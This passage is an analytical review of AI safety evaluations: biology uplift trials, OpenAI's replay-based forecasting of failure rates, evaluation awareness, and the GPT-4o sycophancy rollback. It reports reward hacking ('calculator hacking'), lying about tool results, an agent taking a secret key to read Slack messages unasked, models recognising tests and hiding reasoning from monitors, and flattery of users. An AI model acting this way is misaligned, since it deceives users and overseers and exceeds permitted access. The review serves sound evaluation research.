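The same survey is a rare attempt to connect an uplift trial to an estimate of real harm. Parry and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered both before and after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. When respondents were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group succeeded, their median estimate was 0.7%.

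A small reduction seems sensible after a trial that ruled out a very large effect on one part of the problem. But the estimates are mostly judgement. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread, so the differences between respondents were far larger than the change in their estimates.

### What the pooled analysis adds

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. This gave them much more data, since 95 people succeeded at cell culture alone. They assumed that AI's effects on the five tasks differ but resemble one another, so their statistical model pulls the estimate for each task towards the average, most strongly for tasks with few successes. The model also allows for differences in skill between participants.

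The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the assumptions of their statistical model are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence alone, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model gave 1.32 because it also used the better results from outside that sequence.

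This analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers had not planned it before the trial. Analysts who choose a method after seeing the data can end up with one that gives a more interesting answer, even if they try to be fair. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the model that best predicted data not used to fit it. The other models they tried gave similar pooled estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed.

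Pooling may also mislead if the tasks are too different. Most participants managed cell culture, and AI's clear instructions for it may be weak evidence of whether AI can help with molecular cloning, where the models often gave wrong answers. The pooled figure is a reasonable best guess and makes a large effect look unlikely, but it doesn't establish that AI helped. If the researchers register the same analysis before a second trial, a similar result will be much stronger evidence.

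### Novices or experts

One objection to the trial is that it should have studied people with some training instead of novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before beginners do. If regulators wait for a trial to show that novices have become dangerous, they may miss when AI first starts helping people with some training. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo put people with graduate degrees in charge of its biological weapons programme, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher.

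The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the chance. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Experts would then account for more of the successful attacks only if each were over 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. The gap could be that large, because a novice's chance of completing a real weapons project may be close to zero. Hong and colleagues' participants had a stocked laboratory, and fewer than one in ten completed even the simplified core sequence.

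Some evidence suggests that experts benefit from AI. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists with doctorates who planned catastrophic scenarios scored an average of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, although none of their plans was fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use agents to test many more designs than before. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This suggests that the people to worry about include some with training, although it doesn't show that Claude made those scientists more capable.

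Righetti agrees that researchers should start piloting trials with experts, and explains why few have done so. Experts are harder to recruit, success is hard to define when a team is trying to invent something new, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than beginners. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and so serves as their own control. This would need far fewer people, but the two tasks would have to be equally hard, and participants who used AI in the first task might apply what they learned from it in the second.

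Novices and specialists both matter, but for different decisions. A trial of novices provides evidence about how many more people might become able to do what specialists can already do, but very little about whether specialists could do something new.

### Practice, bad advice and the time limit

Another objection is that the participants did not know how to use AI well. They had only a four-hour introductory class, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could have used one to help diagnose a problem. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices answering biology questions on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone, but that the models often did better when they answered on their own. If users improve with practice, Hong and colleagues' trial may understate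 what the same models could do for a more determined person.

However, people who used AI more heavily in the laboratory trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

The models' mistakes also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations and notebooks from the molecular cloning task, focusing on the choice of materials and method, which participants could work out on a computer before any lab work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29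 were using materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly went on to succeed, or 21%, which suggests that most of the difficulty lay in the manual work. On the new count it is 12 of 29, or 41%, so bad advice was a larger part of the problem than it had seemed. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. These figures also cover only the AI group, so they do not show how much better than the control group it would have done with better advice.

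AI developers can fix bad advice more easily than novices' poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift even if the new participants were no better at using AI.

The time limit could also have hidden an effect. Participants had up to 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks at home, whereas a real attacker might spend months. The AI group generally got further through the tasks, so with more time some of its members might have finished them. But the control group would also have had more time, and in molecular cloning the AI group's lead disappeared at the last step, so a longer trial is the only good way to find out whether the time limit mattered.

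In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants didn't have to avoid the police. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a participant could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

### Models that had already been replaced

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex. Righetti notes that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial itself. The AI group received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, so the treatment changed partway through, but the group did most of its work with older models.

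Righetti argues that trials this long cannot fit into the days or weeks between the end of a model's training and its release. He proposes running them about twice a year, separately from individual releases, to check whether the faster tests measure something real. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a running trial would be fairly cheap. The proposal suits only hosted models, because the developer must be able to tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem.

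After seeing the 2025 results, respondents in the forecasting survey did not expect rapid change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the old models' mistakes had disappeared. Parry and colleagues also point out that forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future trials could find.

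### Trial evidence and precaution in release decisions

AI companies have tightened safeguards before any trial proved their models dangerous. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards when it released the model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons. Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. With nine people in each group, such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting uplift only if AI raises scores by about 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect, so finding no significant uplift would have given little reassurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

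A few weeks later, the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial used Claude Opus 4 and other models, without significant benefit on the main outcome. Anthropic may still have been right to add the safeguards, because it was acting on the possibility of a catastrophe and the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. A company that wants to cite a trial as grounds for removing safeguards should name in advance the largest uplift it would accept, then show that the trial's whole interval lies below it. If that limit were a doubling of the success rate, this trial would not meet it, because its interval extends to 2.62 times.

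Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial closely match the people described in CB-1, but the trial provides almost no evidence about CB-2.

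Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has crossed CB-1. The company treats these models as though they have and applies classifiers, access controls and other protections. It also says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment, and may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections are already in place.

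For CB-2, the company relied partly on specialists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's, the biologists gave it a median of 2, and nobody gave it a 4. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of the plant disease specialists from that of the other biologists, which suggests that AI had closed much of the gap between them. But the exercise had no group without AI, so it could not measure uplift. Testers also noticed that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, which supports the argument that experts benefit sooner than novices.

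Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, and the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same weaknesses, and it kept the expanded biology safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Comparing each model with the last is a sensible way to save effort, but several modest improvements can add up to a large one. Occasional laboratory trials would help detect this.

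Precautionary classifiers also block legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Fable 5 by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. Righetti advises building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, partly to give developers time to reduce such false alarms. He also wants companies to think in advance about which trial results would make them act.

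Even a good trial cannot settle a decision if the company later changes the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had made its threshold for novel weapons harder to cross. The threshold previously covered significant help to attackers in general, but now covers only the ability to replace scarce, world-class expertise. Anthropic described the change as a clarification in its system card and as a revision in its policy. It justified the new wording by arguing that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. If that is wrong, a model could remove some other obstacle, such as the time a competent team needs, and still fall below the threshold. A trial with expert teams could test the assumption by recording where they get stuck without AI and how much further they get with it.

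## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's failures

OpenAI's deployment simulation replays users' past conversations through a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. It is quick enough to run just before a release, unlike the eight-week biology trial, which tested how much AI helps people with a difficult task.

OpenAI used early versions of the method in its safety reports for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 before Williams and colleagues published a full account in June 2026.

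### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and delete the rest. The new model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product. For example, if they draw a user's follow-up question about a tax form, the prefix contains the user's first question, ChatGPT's answer and the follow-up.

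Once they have a large number of replies, the researchers run an automated audit to find kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on their list. They add any important ones, then freeze the instructions for the graders, the AI models that label each reply. This prevents anyone from changing the definition of a failure later to make a forecast look better. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

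Let *X* be the new model, *Y* the old one and *c* a category of failure. The forecast rate, *r*_c(*X* → *Y*), is the share of replies that fail when *X* answers prefixes from *Y*'s conversations. The realized rate, *r*_c(*X*), is the share that fail when real users talk to *X*. The symmetric multiplicative error is whichever of these two ratios is larger:

error = max[*r*_c(*X* → *Y*) / *r*_c(*X*), *r*_c(*X*) / *r*_c(*X* → *Y*)]

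A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the actual rate is 10 failures per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. The researchers add half a failure to each count so that the ratio stays finite when a count is zero.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation produced a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Over a billion replies, that would mean 352,000 cases instead of the forecast 17,000.

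### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the forecasts cover the three later models. Eleven of the 20 categories were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly kinds of misaligned behaviour, which goes against what users or developers want, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

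Across the resulting 60 forecasts, the median error was about 1.5. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some failures are more than 100 times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which ones were common would also achieve a high correlation.

The GPT-5.4 results show how uneven the forecasts were. All rates in this table are per 100,000 replies.

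| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if rate had stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
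| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation forecast a rate far below even GPT-5.2's. Over all 20 categories, the median error of the GPT-5.4 forecasts was about 1.5, and assuming GPT-5.2's rates would have given almost the same median error.

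A developer may care more about whether a failure will become more common than about its exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", real user requests that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the categories. Where the realized rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts did so in seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* summarised this as predicting error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure covers only these larger changes, and nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

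In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That is a weakness of a small, fixed test, but it leaves only two cases in which the prompts predicted a change in one direction and the simulation correctly predicted the opposite.

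Wrongly forecasting a decrease is more dangerous than wrongly forecasting an increase, because it can reassure a developer who should be worried. The simulation forecast a decrease in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and in five of those the realized rate rose. Most of these rises were small, but GPT-5.2's rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 when the simulation had forecast a fall of about a third. Nine of the 11 forecast increases were correct, so a forecast increase may deserve more weight than a forecast decrease, though the samples are small.

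### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues had registered two hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance: that the simulation would forecast its failures better than the previous model's rates, and better than the difficult prompts. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a failure probability *p*, and graders find *K* failures in *N* replies, the score is

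−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

and a lower score is better.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates no better than assuming it would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (P = 0.66). This is a poor result for an elaborate method, since using the old rates requires no new testing.

However, the score gives most weight to common failures. Underestimating the rate of fabricated facts 2.5-fold worsened the simulation's score about 40 times as much as underestimating the rate of extremism 3.5-fold. The average therefore depended mainly on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, where the simulation did badly, and on lying about tools, where it did well. The average is limited evidence for a developer worried about less common but more serious failures.

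Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This is partly automatic, because using the old rate as a forecast assumes no change, which is nearly correct when the rate barely changes and off by at least 1.5-fold in the 11 categories. Developers run tests mainly to catch large changes, so the eight successes matter. But errors in the stable categories will produce false alarms, and before release a developer can't tell which categories are stable.

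To forecast rates from the difficult prompts, the researchers fitted a line relating test scores to realized rates in each category. The simulation beat these forecasts in six of nine categories, with a P value of 0.047. To calculate the P value, they went through all 512 combinations of keeping or reversing the sign of each category's difference. In 24 of them, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual average did.

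The fitted lines were a weak baseline because each rested on only three earlier models. The simulation's advantage over them was also narrow, with two categories supplying about three-quarters of it. In one of these, non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 passed all the difficult prompts, so the fitted line forecast only 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

The timing also complicates the results. The researchers filed their first forecasts in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts. In one, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

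| Version of the analysis | P value against previous rates | P value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after the change but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that OpenAI had before release did not significantly beat either rival. The researchers say that the 0.047 does not confirm their hypothesis, because they made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. The April forecasts are still a fair test of the improved method, since nobody could have adjusted it to fit outcomes they had not seen, but those forecasts do not show how well informed OpenAI was on the day of release. OpenAI's public announcement called the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered without mentioning the later change or the failure to beat the previous rates overall.

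### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, for instance in how its tools behave. It can also go wrong because users ask the new model for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations after release. In their notation, the ratio of the forecast to the realized rate splits into two parts:

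*r*_c(*X* → *Y*) / *r*_c(*X*) = [*r*_c(*X* → *X*) / *r*_c(*X*)] × [*r*_c(*X* → *Y*) / *r*_c(*X* → *X*)]

The first part isolates the effect of the simulated environment by comparing a replay of the new model's conversations with what really happened in them. The second isolates the effect of changes in what users ask by comparing the new model's replies to new and old prefixes in the same simulated environment. The two effects can partly or fully cancel, so a forecast can be accurate by luck, as when the environment halves the measured rate and the old prefixes double it.

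The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. OpenAI considers the finding good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how users will change. That is reasonable, but only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

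A developer can do part of this check before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known failure rates. A large gap in a category suggests that the forecast for that category is unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported such gaps for GPT-5.4, called the method "still experimental", and said its biases were sometimes significant. It also forecast that GPT-5.5 would fabricate more facts, but warned that some of these cases might be false positives caused by the software that removes personal details from conversations. For example, if the software deletes a name and the model later uses it, a grader might think the model made it up.

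The researchers used prefixes from a long period, but later thought that taking them from the latest weeks instead might also have improved the forecasts. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. The researchers can't be sure that more recent prefixes would have been better, because OpenAI also changed the instructions it gives ChatGPT during these periods.

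### Calculator hacking and the search for new failures

A developer must know that a failure exists before forecasting its rate. Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, first appeared with GPT-5.1. In reward hacking, a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what its developers intended. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations during these releases.

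The researchers' audit found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and they conclude that it would have revealed the problem before the real release. But they ran this test after OpenAI had discovered the behaviour in real use. The result shows that the audit can find one fairly common failure, and the researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

GPT-5.4 did not provide a second example, because an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, a rate at which they would expect about 20 cases in the sample. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit always notices a kind that appears at least ten times.

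OpenAI tested a similar assumption on its coding agents. An AI monitor rates the severity of the agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means a reasonable user would strongly object. OpenAI removed one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still detect examples of that category. Of the real cases rated 3, the altered monitor still rated 95% at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed more than half of these cases if the category had been new.

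### Simulated tools for coding agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their next step may depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original task. To keep an unreleased agent from acting on live systems, Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the response to each tool call. They gave this simulator the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

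The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when it was included, about the rate expected from guessing. The record of the original task is least useful when the new model takes a different approach, so simulations may be less realistic for models that behave very differently from their predecessors.

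OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.5. The replay indicated that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly in minor ways. Both models reached severity 3 in about 0.01% of cases. Reviewers traced much of the difference to specific habits, such as taking action when the user had only asked a question. A developer can use such details to correct a model even if the forecast rate is approximate.

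By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat system, without asking permission.

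The gap between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. Both models had the same tasks, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on real traffic. The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level for harmful actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this is still consistent with a rate of up to about one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI warns that its employees use Codex differently from its customers, so these results are better evidence about risks inside the company than about the risks of public release.

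### Whether models noticed the replay

The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists making tests resemble deployment as one way to reduce evaluation awareness.

Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 generate new replies to its own users' conversations. Separate copies of the model labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones and far below the 99% to 100% for ordinary tests. Many of the real conversations that the copies mislabelled as tests seemed to involve schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

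The researchers also examined the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones. In two groups of tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the rates were 1.2% and 26.8%. "Metagaming", or reasoning about how others will grade or monitor the model, occurred in 0.076% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones and 62% to 76% of cases in those tests.

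Awareness was lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests this is because broken tools and other surprises make models suspect a test.

These figures are good evidence that chat replays avoid the obvious clues that they are tests. They do not rule out that a model can tell replays from real use, because it could label 5% of each as tests and still behave differently in the two. A model can also recognise a test without showing it in its written reasoning. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no sign of either in its reasoning.

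Coding agents may be more likely to suspect that they are being tested. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. The original records came from a mix of other models, so Astra might have suspected a test just as often on real tasks. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had expressed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at severity 3.

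OpenAI prefers another measure of realism, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pick the original record from a pair. It chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time. But this only measures what GPT-5.6 Sol can detect, and Astra, a more capable model, may detect more.

### Rare failures, new uses and hidden reasoning

OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain only one failure that rare on average, and by the rule of three, a sample with none would still be consistent with a rate as high as about one in 67,000. Investigators might improve on this by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If 1% of conversations concern weapons, for example, they could make these half of the sample and give each failure among them one-fiftieth of its usual weight in the overall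 rate. This would help only if they knew which conversations were likely to cause the failure.

Targeted tests are still necessary. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises modelled on earlier incidents, and in one version it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Ordinary coding tasks rarely give a model reason to attack outside targets, so replaying them would give little warning. The institute's runs also don't show how often such attacks would happen in real use, partly because Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated.

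Users also change what they ask when a model gains new abilities. If the old model could not control a browser, few of its conversations will contain requests for that, and replaying them will provide little evidence about how the new model handles such requests. The four releases in the study were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden jump in capabilities.

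The replay also stops after one reply, or one turn of an agent's work, so it cannot show how a user would respond or whether a small mistake would grow over a long conversation. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. For long-running agents, OpenAI recommends tests that match the length of real tasks.

The ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. People planning something harmful might well prefer temporary chats, and a program that sends thousands of requests would be part of the excluded software traffic. The forecasts could therefore be accurate for the included conversations and still underestimate misuse.

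Grader error is harder to notice, because the same graders measure both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose the true failure rate is 20 per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, and the grader catches half of the failures. Both measured rates will be 10 per 100,000, so the forecast will look perfect even though the model fails twice as often as measured. Comparing the grader's results with human ratings can reveal such errors. When OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts that people had rated at severity 3, the monitor caught 97.6% across ten attempts on each. On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69%.

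Graders often rely on a model's chain of thought to tell a lie from an honest mistake. If a new model leaves incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, its measured failure rate will fall in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include such thoughts and could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on these findings, calls it "exactly the scary combination" when a model seems to misbehave less but is better at hiding its actions.

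This weakens the comparison between Astra's 34 flags and its predecessor's 73, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the models' reasoning. It probably does not explain the whole difference. Many serious acts, such as deleting files or disabling a monitoring system, are visible in an agent's actions, and Astra also misbehaved less in several tests based on actions. The replay provides much weaker evidence about subtle deception, such as deliberately doing poor work.

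### A public version for outside auditors

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside auditors cannot normally replay them. WildChat, a public alternative, contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these conversations.

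The average error with WildChat was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. These are means, so they are higher than the median of about 1.5. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is enough to help an auditor decide what to investigate, but not to settle a close comparison between two models.

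Auditors also usually cannot see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.115). *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five OpenAI models, found that predictions for concealed uncertainty worsened most. That makes sense, because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

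Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But errors were about 37 times as large for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll linked to agents as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Old chats like these provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours with many tools.

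A public dataset also lets auditors compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models had also appeared in an earlier comparison by Anthropic researchers, which used Petri, a tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency to misbehave, or that both methods mostly measure the general quality of a model's answers.

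Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the test with o3 as the judge and got nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check. Auditors also depend on OpenAI to tell them how closely WildChat matches real use, because only the company can measure the realized rates. They would depend on it less if it published those rates after every release, so that outsiders could score their own forecasts. Outsiders would also need newer conversations that developers had not seen, since a company could train its models to behave well on WildChat.

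## An A/B test that missed a harm: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A replay of old conversations can forecast only the failures that its graders look for. Similarly, a live A/B test measures only what the company running it chooses to count. In April 2025 OpenAI ran an A/B test of an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and found that users liked it. The company released the update to everyone and withdrew it a few days later because it was sycophantic.

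Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that after the update, ChatGPT told a user who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

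OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff then monitored user feedback and other early signals for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a user's message. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

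### The checks before release

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were generally good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. Neither set tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

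The risk was foreseeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites 2023 Anthropic research which found that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one.

In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI mentions only a "small number" of users and gives no effect sizes.

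In the remaining, less formal check, experienced staff talked to the model at length to judge how it behaved, and some said it felt slightly off. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and they set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

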